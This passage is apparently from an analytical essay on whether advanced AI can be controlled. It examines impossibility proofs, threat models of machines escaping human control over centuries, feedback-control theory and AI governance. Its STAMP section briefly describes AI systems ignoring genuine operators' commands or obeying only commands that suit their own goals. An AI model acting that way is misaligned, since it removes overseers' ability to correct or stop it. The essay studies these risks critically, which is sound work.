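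Yampolskiy adds impossibility results from thirteen fields, and says that a solution to the control problem would imply that many of them are wrong. This would follow only if controlling AI required solving the problems that the theorems show to be unsolvable. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, but countries can still hold acceptable elections. He also quotes David Wolpert's work in physics on the limits of any device that predicts or controls. One of Wolpert's results is that no two distinguishable devices can control each other, which still allows people to control a machine that doesn't control them. Another is that no general-purpose control apparatus can work perfectly in all situations, but a thermostat can do its job without being general-purpose or perfect.

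### Why no procedure can recognise every harmful program

Computer science offers a more rigorous argument. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of programs that is semantic, meaning that it depends on what a program computes and not on how its text looks, and non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it. For any such property, no algorithm always finishes and gives the right answer about every program. Rice's theorem covers whether a program returns zero for every input, but not whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting them.

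*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves the same about harm. It divides containment into two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) determines whether program *R* will harm people when given input *D*. Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the program if it will and lets it run if it won't. The proof that nobody can write Harm goes as follows.

1. Suppose somebody has written Harm, and that it always finishes with the correct answer.
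2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. (*T* is a program here, not a set of states.) It runs in isolation, so running it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and only then.
5. So the answer that Harm gives about HaltHarm also reveals whether *T* halts on *I*.
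6. This would work for every program and every input, which Turing proved impossible. So nobody can have written Harm.

For example, *T* could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To determine whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

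The proof is valid, but it does not depend on the machine being intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program, receives input as complex as the state of the world, and can take at least one harmful action. A laptop with an internet connection comes close to meeting these assumptions. They concede the point, noting that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain reaction that ends in nuclear war, but people use their phones every day with good reason for confidence. They say it is not obvious whether the same "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence.

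### What the proof leaves possible

The theorem proves that every checker fails on some program, but that program can differ from one checker to the next. The case for uncontrollability needs something closer to the stronger claim that there is a single program on which every checker fails, which the theorem does not prove.

Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to illustrate how hard the problem is, but the example also shows that particular cases can be solved without a general algorithm. Among simple computing machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general, and in 2016 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them by combining different methods, and proved that the existing record holder, which runs for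 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. The difficulty rises steeply with size, however. One six-state machine runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, and AI programs are far larger.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that engineers can design a machine with safety in mind rather than having to work out how to control one that has arrived from outer space. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop a similar idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that nobody can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether its outputs meet a chosen standard, but they argue that engineers can build models that meet it by combining operations from a finite set already proven to do so. They also want a guarantee that every model halts after finitely many steps. Their approach works if the rules for combining operations ensure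 that the resulting model meets the standard too.

Yampolskiy answers Russell by arguing that safety researchers probably won't build the first AGI. A leading AI conference attracted about 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there might have had 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI, which leaves a 91% chance that people will have to deal with an arbitrary one. These figures are very rough. Developers who don't attend the workshop still choose the design, the training data and the tests, so their product isn't arbitrary in Rice's sense, although a trained neural network resembles a found object more than a handwritten program does. The estimate supports the claim that the first AGI will be uncontrolled, but it isn't evidence that it will be uncontrollable.

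Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a better answer in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He points out that checking a finite machine may take impossibly long even when it is possible in principle. A program that accepts 300 bits of input has 2^300 possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He argues that no verifier for highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and fast all at once. A system that rewrites itself creates a further problem, because a certificate for one version may not cover the next. He applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting process to argue that no algorithm can tell in every case whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

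This conclusion seems too strong. A chess program could constantly rewrite its own strategy but have to send every move through a small, fixed checker that blocks illegal ones. Its behaviour would change with every rewrite, but a single proof about the checker would guarantee that it never makes an illegal move. Gumbau Mezquita regards such shields as a sacrifice of generality, and the program must indeed be unable to rewrite the checker, but it could still become the best chess player in the world. The greater difficulty is that nobody has defined harm as exactly as the rules of chess define an illegal move.

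### The cost of caution

A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject all others, including any it hasn't settled when time runs out. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker can make mistakes, but only by rejecting harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this approach by definition, since they count a machine as containable only if the controller also lets it act whenever it is harmless. Their impossibility result depends on that second requirement, which a controller doesn't have to meet if its only job is to keep harm within bounds.

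The checker also rejects harmless programs that it cannot prove harmless. Suppose that developers submit 1,000 programs, of which 10 are harmful, and the checker can prove that 300 are harmless. It blocks all 10 harmful programs but also 690 harmless ones. A checker that rejected every program would be safe but useless. Developers can get more harmless programs accepted by writing them in a restricted form that is easier to verify, as engineers have done for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which people would want for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They are probably right that caution reduces usefulness most when the task is most general, but a system can be controllable even if controlling it makes it much less useful.

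A proof also does not cover everything that happens when people use a program. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers that a piece of code might have bugs because he had only proved it correct, not tried it. A pharmacy program proven to calculate the right dose from a patient's weight in kilograms can still harm a child if a nurse enters the weight in pounds.

### Landry and Ellen's argument from physical needs

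Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, whom he mentors, are more concerned with machinery than with programs. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen adopts Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition of control in theory, but says that controlling AGI in practice requires tracking "effects internally to then correct for those effects externally". *Limits to Control* also states this requirement. Ellen's paper defines AGI as safe if the conditions it changes on Earth stay within "the environmental range that humans need to survive". It defines "long term" as "into perpetuity" in theory and "over a thousand years" in practice. This standard is undemanding in requiring only survival, but very demanding in how long survival must last.

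The argument starts from the limits of tracking a system's effects. Sensors miss things, models simplify, and corrections have side effects. People can catch some of the resulting errors in today's machines, but Landry and Ellen are concerned with a self-sufficient population of learning machines, one that operates, repairs and manufactures itself without people. It would have to include mines, chemical plants and chip factories. They argue that its parts would affect one another and their surroundings in far more ways than any built-in controller could follow. This is a problem if, as Ashby's principle of requisite variety holds, a controller needs enough responses to match the disturbances.

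Some parts would have untracked effects that happened to help those parts last longer or multiply, and these parts would become more common. This natural selection would occur even if no machine intended it. The machines would also have different physical needs from people, who need moderate temperatures, air and water. Hardware tolerates a much wider range of conditions, and its manufacture involves extreme heat and toxic chemicals. Landry and Ellen conclude that the machines would gradually change the planet to suit their own needs, until people could no longer live on it. They call this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material something is made of. Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years.

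Selection can be powerful on this timescale, but a controller can counter it without tracking every component. Suppose that one component in a million has a side effect that helps it multiply 1% faster than the others in each generation. After about 1,390 generations, such components will make up half the population, which takes 116 years if a generation lasts a month. If a controller finds and removes 2% of them in each generation, however, their number relative to the others changes by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, so they slowly die out.

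Ellen makes the good reply that a controller removes only the variants it can detect, which leaves more room for those it can't. If the controller never finds a particular variant, the factor stays at 1.01. The argument therefore requires harmful variants that escape every possible controller. It isn't obvious that such variants must exist, because the harm consists of changes to the environment, and people could measure some of these directly without knowing which component caused them. Ellen answers that temperature and pressure are misleadingly easy examples, and that the machines would need countless subtler conditions. Even if people noticed the changes, they might be unable to stop machinery that no longer needed humans.

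### The debate on LessWrong

The most persistent critic on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, agreed that the pressure from physical needs is real but denied that it must prevail. The critic argued that people and societies have resisted dangerous or tempting incentives for generations, and that designers could try to give AI systems similar restraint. The critic cited India, where the Hindu majority has long refused to use cattle for meat.

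Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is very little time in evolutionary terms. He added that cattle and people are both mammals with similar needs, while self-sufficient machines would gain nothing from keeping people alive. Restraint would also have to hold across virtually the whole population of machines, because a few unrestrained machines could keep multiplying. The point about time is a problem for his own side, since Landry expects extinction within 500 years and Hindu restraint has probably lasted longer. Ellen could answer that machine generations would be much shorter than human ones. His point about shared needs is stronger. Another commenter noted that the Indian custom also has an economic use, because a family with too little grazing land can let its cow wander onto other people's. So the custom isn't purely a case of resisting incentives, though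 this also suggests that restraint lasts longer when it brings an economic benefit.

The critic also suggested protecting people with many redundant safeguards, so that harm would occur only if all of them failed at once. If ten independent safeguards each had a 10% chance of failing each year, all ten would fail together about once in 10 billion years. Ellen replied that redundancy works for aircraft software because conditions are stable, while AGI would keep changing in ways that the original safeguards could not contain. This is probably his best reply, because the calculation doesn't hold if one change can disable several safeguards together. But it shows only that fixed safeguards may be unreliable. Ellen would also have to show that nobody, including the AGI itself, could update them fast enough.

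The critic concluded more broadly that the argument shows at best a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility, because one can describe simple worlds in which a learning system manages its own side effects. Ellen answered that the real world contains a "fundamental inequality" between control, which works through a limited set of signals, and selection, which works on all the effects. One reader thought Ellen had asserted this more than proven it. The inequality doesn't show that control is impossible, because a thermostat controls hardly any of the movements of the air molecules in a room but still keeps the temperature within bounds. Ellen could fairly reply that selection doesn't act on air molecules, but he would then have to show that selection for lethal effects must outpace every controller, and comparing the number of controlled and uncontrolled effects doesn't show that.

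Ellen also said that if the control problem were unsolvable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development. This may well be right as policy, but it gives up the claim that AGI is inherently uncontrollable.

### Which systems meet the conditions

Yampolskiy's conclusion and the undecidability proof both depend on requiring perfection, the first a complete absence of risk and the second a checker that is never wrong about any program. No technology in use is free of all risk, so the first requirement does not set general learning systems apart. Even the best human players cannot reliably predict the moves of chess programs, but users can switch the programs off at any time. No system in use is a superintelligence that redesigns itself without human involvement.

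Landry and Ellen's theoretical definition requires safety to last for unlimited time. If a catastrophe has the same probability every year, however small, it is almost certain to happen eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years is about 37%, and for 10,000 years it is less than 1 in 20,000. But if the risk starts at 0.1% a year and people halve it every century, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe forever is about 82%. So disaster is certain over unlimited time only if the risk cannot keep falling fast enough. People replace most computers within a few years, so no individual device has to meet this test.

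The physical argument also applies only to machinery that no longer depends on people, and no such machinery exists. AI systems run on chips from factories that employ thousands of people, and on electricity from grids that people maintain. Computer viruses are the closest example of the selection the argument describes, because they copy themselves and antivirus programs remove only the ones they detect, leaving the others to spread. But viruses run on machines that people build and can wipe.

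Many systems, including phones, laptops and AI systems that write and execute code, do meet the condition of being able to run practically any program. Turing's proof requires unlimited memory, which no real device has, but a single kilobyte can be in about 10^2,466 different states, too many for anyone to check. People mostly control these devices without trying to predict what every program will do. A phone's operating system denies an app access to the camera unless the owner allows it, whatever the app is computing. Attackers sometimes get around such limits, and engineers then have to repair them.

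## The view that feedback can control what cannot be predicted

Control engineers more often correct errors after they appear than set limits in advance, as a phone's operating system does. They answer step four by arguing that a controller can keep a system within bounds without predicting what will disturb it, if it can measure and act on the system well enough. They can also calculate how good the measurements and corrections must be.

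### A system with unpredictable shocks

Suppose that a number *x*, the state, measures how far a system is from where its controller wants it. At each step the state changes according to the rule

next *x* = 1.2*x* + *u* + *w*,

where *u* is a correction that the controller chooses and *w* is a shock. Nobody can predict the shock, except that it lies between −1 and 1. A broom balanced upright on someone's hand behaves roughly like this, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. Without corrections, an error of 1 grows to about 38 in twenty steps, even if no more shocks occur.

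If the controller measures *x* at every step and chooses *u* = −1.2*x*, the correction cancels the growth and the next *x* equals the shock *w*. A state of 0.7 would grow to 0.84, so the controller subtracts 0.84. If a shock of −0.4 then arrives, the next state is −0.4, and the controller adds 0.48. Without anyone predicting the shocks, the state stays between −1 and 1 forever under any sequence of shocks within the limits, even one that an opponent picks.

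Unpredictability still limits control. Each shock arrives after the controller has chosen its correction, so no controller can hold the state at exactly 0 or guarantee a narrower band. Someone who could foresee the shocks could cancel them too. Like the thermostat, this controller bounds the state but cannot steer it exactly.

A defender of step four could object that the growth factor of 1.2 and the limits on the shocks are themselves predictions, but the rule *u* = −1.2*x* doesn't use the limits. If a shock exceeded them and pushed the state to 3, the next correction would still cancel it. The limits are needed only to predict how wide the band will be.

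The controller uses the growth factor, but a rough value is enough. If the true factor is *a*, the correction leaves (*a* − 1.2)*x* uncancelled, and old errors die out as long as *a* is between 0.2 and 2.2. With a true factor of 1.5, the state ends up within about 1.43 of the target instead of within 1. With a true factor of 2.3, each error would grow by 10% a step and control would fail. It would also fail if the controller pushed in the wrong direction. So control does need a modest "if this, then that" prediction, but it can be quite inaccurate.

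### Late measurements, weak corrections and missing information

Suppose next that every measurement arrives five steps late. The controller can work out how the old state would have developed since then, because it has the growth factor and a record of its own corrections. It has no record of the five shocks since the measurement, and a sixth will strike before the new correction takes effect. In the worst case all six push the same way. The newest hasn't grown yet and the oldest has grown by a factor of 1.2^5, so together they amount to

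1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + 1.2^3 + 1.2^4 + 1.2^5 ≈ 9.9.

No controller can guarantee a narrower band than this, because none of its measurements depend on those six shocks. The band widens to about 32 with a delay of ten steps, and to about 225 with a delay of twenty.

A controller needs some prediction even to achieve the 9.9. If it treated the old measurement as current, it would keep correcting errors it had already corrected. Starting from an error of 1, with no shocks, it would drive the state to about −10 by the eleventh step, and the swings would keep growing. The later the measurements arrive, the more the controller has to predict the effects of its own actions, though it still doesn't have to predict the shocks.

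Control can also fail because the corrections are too weak. Suppose the measurements are prompt again, but no correction can exceed 2. From a positive state *x*, the worst shock adds 1 and the strongest correction subtracts 2, so the next state is 1.2*x* − 1. This is no larger than *x* only if *x* is at most 5. From a state of 4, the controller can bring the system back within 1 in eight steps, whatever the shocks. Between 5 and 15, recovery depends on the shocks, and a bad run of them can make the state keep growing. Beyond 15, the state grows even if every shock is −1, because 1.2*x* − 3 is then larger than *x*.

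Together, the two defects leave the controller unable to guarantee that the state will stay within any band. Measurements that are five steps late allow the state to reach 9.9, which is outside the range in which a correction of 2 is sure to work.

The third threat is missing information. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) reports the data-rate theorem. Under this theorem, for a system like this one, with growth factor *a* and bounded shocks, a controller can keep the state bounded if and only if it receives more than log2(*a*) bits per step on average. For a factor of 1.2, the threshold is about 0.26 bits per step.

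Each step stretches the range of possible states by 20%, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve it. One answer every three steps is enough to keep the state within a loose band of about 27 on either side, because the range grows by a factor of only 1.73 between answers. One answer every four steps is too few, because the range grows by a factor of 2.07 between answers. The controller then loses track of the state, whatever questions it asks and however strong its corrections are.

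A controller can keep an unstable system within bounds using very little information. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that learns only whether the state is above or below zero. If the state grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step and is then shifted by a shock of up to 1 in either direction, the paper's formula implies that the controller can keep it within 2.5 of zero. For example, if the state is between 0 and 2.5, growth takes it to between 0 and 3, a correction of −1.5 moves it to between −1.5 and 1.5, and the shock leaves it between −2.5 and 2.5.

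Their main result removes the limits on the shocks and requires only that very large ones be rare enough. From time to time, the controller uses its one bit to check whether the state is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the state, then resumes normal corrections. The guarantee is weaker because large excursions occasionally occur and only the average size of the error stays bounded. But since the controller needs neither a list of possible incidents nor a maximum size for them, the result partly answers Luhmann and Kallinikos's objection that designers can protect a system only against incidents they have imagined.

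All these results are for linear systems, in which doubling the state doubles its effect on the next step. When the growth factor is uncertain, the required data rate also depends on how uncertain it is, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014). For non-linear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that holding the state near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. Demetis and Lee's markets are non-linear, so the figure of log2(*a*) does not automatically apply to them.

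### Kalman's definition of controllability

Around 1960 the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system as controllable if some sequence of corrections can take it from any state to any other. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, use a one-step version, in which every final state must be reachable by at least one control action. In a linear system with *n* variables, the next state is *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is the current state and *u* is the correction. The system is controllable in Kalman's sense exactly when the columns of *B*, *AB*, *A*^2*B* and so on up to *A*^(*n*−1)*B* together span all *n* dimensions. This test depends only on *A* and *B*, so a system can pass it whether or not anyone can predict the shocks that disturb the system.

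A system can fail the test and still be perfectly predictable. Suppose two copies of the model above, without shocks, receive the same correction. *B* is then (1, 1) and *AB* is (1.2, 1.2), which points in the same direction, so the pair is uncontrollable. The difference between the two states grows by 20% a step whatever the controller does, so anyone can calculate it a hundred steps ahead. If one copy had a growth factor of 1.1 instead, *AB* would be (1.2, 1.1), and a shared correction could steer the two copies to any pair of states.

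Kalman's definition requires that the controller be able to steer the system exactly to any state, but it allows corrections of any size and doesn't require the system to stay there. Engineers often settle for a weaker property called stabilisability, which means that whatever the controller can't influence dies out by itself. If the difference between the two copies shrank by 20% a step, for example, nobody would need to steer it. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) assumes only that a system with unknown disturbances is stabilisable. To establish step five this way, its defenders would have to identify a harmful effect that grows and that no possible correction can influence, because the variety of contexts doesn't show that such an effect exists.

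### Variety and information

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, published the principle of requisite variety in the 1950s. The principle holds that if a system faces *D* different disturbances and its regulator has *R* different responses, the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 32 kinds of fault and 8 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain. A program that runs in ten million settings faces far more disturbances than any regulator has responses, so the principle seems to make control hopeless.

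But the principle assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, which often isn't true. A single roof keeps out rain, hail and snow. A working off switch brings a machine to the same stopped state whatever state it was running in. The principle therefore restricts exact steering much more than it restricts bounding or withdrawal. Landry and Ellen would have to show that its assumption holds for the particular effects they expect to kill people.

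Touchette and Lloyd turned this kind of counting into a limit on every controller. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 3 bits for a dial that is equally likely to be at any of eight positions. Open-loop control acts without measuring the state, as a hand brake does, while closed-loop control uses feedback. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that

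reduction with feedback ≤ greatest reduction without feedback + information gathered,

with all three quantities in bits. Each bit that the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a dial's pointer is equally likely to be at any of eight positions, which amounts to 3 bits of uncertainty, and the controller can only turn the dial by an amount it chooses. Turning it blindly doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because every position remains equally likely. A sensor that shows which quarter of the dial the pointer is in supplies 2 bits, and the controller can use them to turn the dial so that only two positions remain possible, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty. But a reset button that sends the pointer to zero from any position removes all 3 bits without measurement. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point about actions that send many states to one.

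Touchette and Lloyd's limit also agrees with the data-rate theorem. In the worked model, growth adds log2(1.2) bits of uncertainty at every step. A correction only shifts the state and removes no uncertainty by itself, so the controller has to gather at least that much information per step to keep up. This information is about the system's current state and doesn't have to include anything about future shocks. The amount needed depends on how fast uncertainty grows, not on how many different things could happen. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control rather than the whole of it. A dial stuck at the wrong number, for example, has no entropy but is not under control.

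### Whether a good regulator must model its system

Defenders of step four can appeal to Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 conclusion that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", although the two proved something narrower. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), their theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state and concerns the simplest of the optimal regulators, where optimal means making the outcome as certain as possible. An optimal regulator may have several equally good responses to some states, but the simplest one always responds to a given state in the same way. Its responses therefore form a reduced copy of the system's states, and this copy is the "model".

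A regulator that chose between two equally good responses by tossing a coin would do just as well without being a model in this sense. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) therefore say in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem doesn't quite prove what its title claims, and they credit two bloggers, John Baez and John Wentworth, with noticing this earlier. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

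Others still accept the strong claim that effective regulation requires an internal model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper that rejects arguments for machine consciousness, accepts it but counts a thermostat as having such a model. If a thermostat qualifies, so does the rule *u* = −1.2*x*, because it assigns one correction to each state. That rule contains no forecast of the shocks, so even the strong claim gives little support to step four.

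Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that covers every successful regulator. They begin with a set of acceptable joint states of the regulator and its environment. Once the pair is in this set, it never leaves. An observer can then attribute a belief to the regulator in each of its internal states, namely that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that internal state. They prove that these beliefs update consistently as sensor readings come in.

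The beliefs may be trivial, however. A doorstop keeps a door open with no sensor or moving parts, and the only belief anyone could attribute to it never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change as she rules out suspects one by one. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

The case of late measurements is better evidence that control can require a substantial model. The amount of modeling the controller needs depends on how late the measurements are and how fast errors grow.

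### Where the loop breaks in AI systems

Safety engineers have long applied this way of thinking to organisations as well as machines. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, developed the STAMP method, which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints. It also covers accidents in which every component worked as intended but they interacted badly, the kind that Demetis and Lee, like Perrow, emphasise. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues apply the method to systems that contain AI. They examine each part of the loop through which people control a process that includes an AI system, looking for places where the loop could break.

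| Part of the loop | In the worked model | A failure that Barrett and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | *u* = −1.2*x* | Officials relax a safeguard because a lucky period has passed without accidents |
| Model of the system | The growth factor of 1.2 | Staff underestimate what the AI system can do |
| Sensor | The measurement of *x* | Feedback is missing, wrong or manipulated |
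| Actuator | Corrections of at most 2 | The AI system treats a genuine operator as an impostor and ignores the command |
| Timing | Measurements five steps late | The AI system acts faster than people can respond |

The worked model supports the conclusion that Barrett and colleagues draw about timing. If feedback arrives too fast for people to react to it, they have to act on predictions, and their predictions of a fast and complex AI system may be poor. Step four comes closest to being true in this case. It would be true of any system that its controllers could not keep up with, slow down, or put under a faster automatic safeguard.

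Some failures of control have nothing to do with prediction. Operators may know that they should take a system offline but refuse because their business depends on it. Controls also decay as staff become complacent, and Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find weaknesses before they cause an accident. An AI system may also obey only the commands that suit its own goals, which is a different problem from random shocks.

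The method's test case is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat conversations for bomb threats. Such a feedback loop could lack a sensor. If analysts read only the conversations that the agents flag, they can't measure how many threats the agents miss, and the system will look equally good whether it misses one threat or a hundred. The analysts could fix this by also reading a random sample of unflagged conversations.

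This method can find weaknesses in a control loop, but it does not show that a repaired loop would work. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their approach is better than others, and they leave open whether it applies to AGI. They suggest that if no effective control structure could exist for a system, trying to design one might help its developers discover this and decide not to build the system. Their method therefore allows that some systems may be uncontrollable, but someone has to find out which ones.

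### Governing without reliable forecasts

Legislators and regulators control AI more slowly than engineers control machines, and with worse information. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, accept most of the claims about AI in the argument's first three steps. They describe AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems with feedback loops, sudden new abilities and failures that spread. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems, up from 2% for earlier models. Kolt and colleagues still conclude that governments should regulate AI, but differently.

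They want governments to be able to act early and on a large scale. Closing borders can stop a pandemic that has barely begun, but does much less once the disease is everywhere. They argue that the case for strong intervention can therefore weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. The worked model behaves the same way when corrections have a maximum size. Controllers are sure to succeed if they act while the state is below 5 and sure to fail if they wait until it has passed 15, although by then nobody doubts that there is a problem. Kolt and colleagues add that human inspectors may be unable to keep up with a tool with very many users, so some oversight may have to be automatic, despite the risks.

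Kolt and colleagues also want rules that change in response to new information, as some environmental regulation does. Several frameworks already allow for revision, including the European Union's AI Act, which has procedures for amending some of its key provisions. But they point out that it's unclear what information would lead the EU to add a type of system to its list of high-risk uses or remove one. In engineering terms, the law has a sensor and an actuator but no stated rule to connect them. They think leaving the rule unstated may be an advantage, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail. That seems right, but discretion also allows officials to do nothing, whereas the futures exchange's pause took effect automatically.

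Finally, they argue that regulators should be willing to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from tests for dangerous capabilities. When harm can spread exponentially, delay multiplies it, whereas the burdens of early precautions usually just add up. The worked model also supports this argument. If a prompt measurement may be wrong by as much as 2, the controller may correct for an error that doesn't exist, and the guaranteed band widens from 1 to 3.4. This is still far narrower than the band of 9.9 that results from waiting five steps for a perfect measurement.

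However, the model assumes that corrections have no drawbacks, which is not true of regulation. Critics of the precautionary principle, which favours acting before anyone has proved harm, object that it sacrifices too many of the benefits of new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that precaution makes most sense when a system is closely connected to others, so that a failure would spread quickly. This is a sensible limit on the principle, but they leave the thresholds to future work.

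### Effects without a target, a sensor or an actuator

A critic can accept what engineers say about brooms and thermostats and still deny that it applies to society. A thermostat has a target temperature, a thermometer to measure the room and a heater to warm it. When a technology affects work, politics or trust, people don't agree on a target, they often have no good way to measure the effect, and nobody is in a position to correct it.

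Both groups of researchers who apply feedback control to AI partly concede this. Barrett and colleagues observe that governments, companies and the public may be unable to agree on safety constraints, even when they all want some, because their values and information differ. Their analysis also excludes systems with no single controller. Kolt and colleagues say that deciding how to interpret the evidence, and whether to act on it, remains a significant challenge.

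The lack of an agreed target is a serious obstacle to control, but it doesn't make a system uncontrollable. People who disagree about the best outcome may still agree on limits. Hardly anyone wants power cuts or a banking collapse, whatever they think AI should do for employment. Where people don't agree even on limits, the effect is uncontrolled in the sense that nobody is directing it towards a shared goal. An agreement, or a government that imposed its own target, would change this without making the technology any more predictable.

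Some institutions already use feedback to try to control effects on a whole society. The Bank of England has a target (2% inflation), a sensor (monthly measurements of prices) and an actuator (an interest rate that it can change). It can't predict wars or harvests, and its decisions take a year or more to have their full effect. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022 and was back at 2% by May 2024. Economists disagree about how much of that fall was due to higher interest rates and how much to falling energy prices, so the episode is only moderate evidence of control. It does show a feedback loop working across an entire economy, with the wide swings expected from late measurements and slow corrections.

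The objection has more force where a sensor or an actuator is missing and would be hard to create. Nobody publishes a monthly index of how much officials have come to depend on AI advice, and no single institution could reduce that dependence even with such an index. Researchers could design surveys or trials in which officials work without the advice, but these would be slow and imprecise. Unlike shocks, people also respond to being measured, for example by improving only what the survey counts. For such effects, the worked model identifies what is missing but gives no reason to expect that control would succeed.

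The balance between growth and delay is probably the most serious difficulty, since nobody has reliable estimates of how fast most social effects of AI grow. Suppose that regulators need two years to notice an effect, agree on a response and enforce it. If the effect doubles every six months, it will be sixteen times as large by the time they act, and a measure that would have been strong enough at the start may be much too weak. If it doubles every ten years, it will have grown by only about 15%, and they will have time to try another response if the first one fails.

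## The view that agency, not complexity, decides what can be controlled

Feedback works only if somebody can choose a target, read a sensor and apply a correction. If nobody can, the effects of even a simple technology are uncontrolled. This suggests a rival view, that what people can control depends on agency rather than complexity. The view combines two easily confused claims. The first is that control requires a controller with goals, information and means, and the second is that a system resists control when it pursues its own goals.

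### Causes without a controller

The claim about controllers rests on a distinction between causation and control, which *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) illustrates with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner who fires a shell causes its whole flight, and can predict fairly well where it will land, but cannot control it once it has left the barrel. A drone pilot keeps control as long as pictures and commands get through. *Elbow Room* (Dennett, 1984) argues similarly that the past does not control people. It causes much of what they do, but it gets no feedback from them, so it can't correct anything.

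People can cause a technology's effects without anyone controlling those effects, often because nobody has the authority or the means. During the Flash Crash, one exchange could halt all trading in the E-Mini, but no single exchange could do the same for shares that traded on several. Complexity doesn't explain this difference, because both markets were full of interacting programs.

An essay by the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, divides control into three orders. First-order control keeps a person or machine in the state that its survival or purpose requires. Second-order control arises when many people pursuing their own purposes create prices, laws and languages that coordinate them all. Third-order control is public policy, through which people act together to change the results. Nobody chooses the outcome of second-order control, so it isn't control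 in the sense of bringing a system into a chosen set of states. If a technology's effects spread through a market, they may be well coordinated and still uncontrolled until a government or some other body acts.

A lack of authority over technical systems doesn't make them uncontrollable, since a new law or treaty could create that authority. But it could explain past failures to control them that might otherwise be attributed to complexity. If nobody had the power to act, the failure is poor evidence that the system was too complex for someone with that power to control.

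A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and hardly anyone would call it an agent. It is still not a counterexample, because its owner chooses the temperature, and agency comes in degrees anyway. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides agency into seven capacities: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. It attributes hardly any agency to a motion-sensitive light switch, and somewhat more to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust. So neither of the two claims depends on machines having minds like people's.

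### Wiener's two devils

The idea that goals make a system hard to control goes back at least to Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener compares science to a game against disorder and asks whether the scientist's opponent is an Augustinian or a Manichaean devil. The Augustinian devil is the absence of order. It may be hard to understand, but it won't change its behaviour to confuse someone who has understood it. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who hides his policy and changes it as soon as anyone begins to discover it. Wiener thought nature was Augustinian, so a physicist can make many mistakes and still succeed, while a chess player can lose a game through a single mistake.

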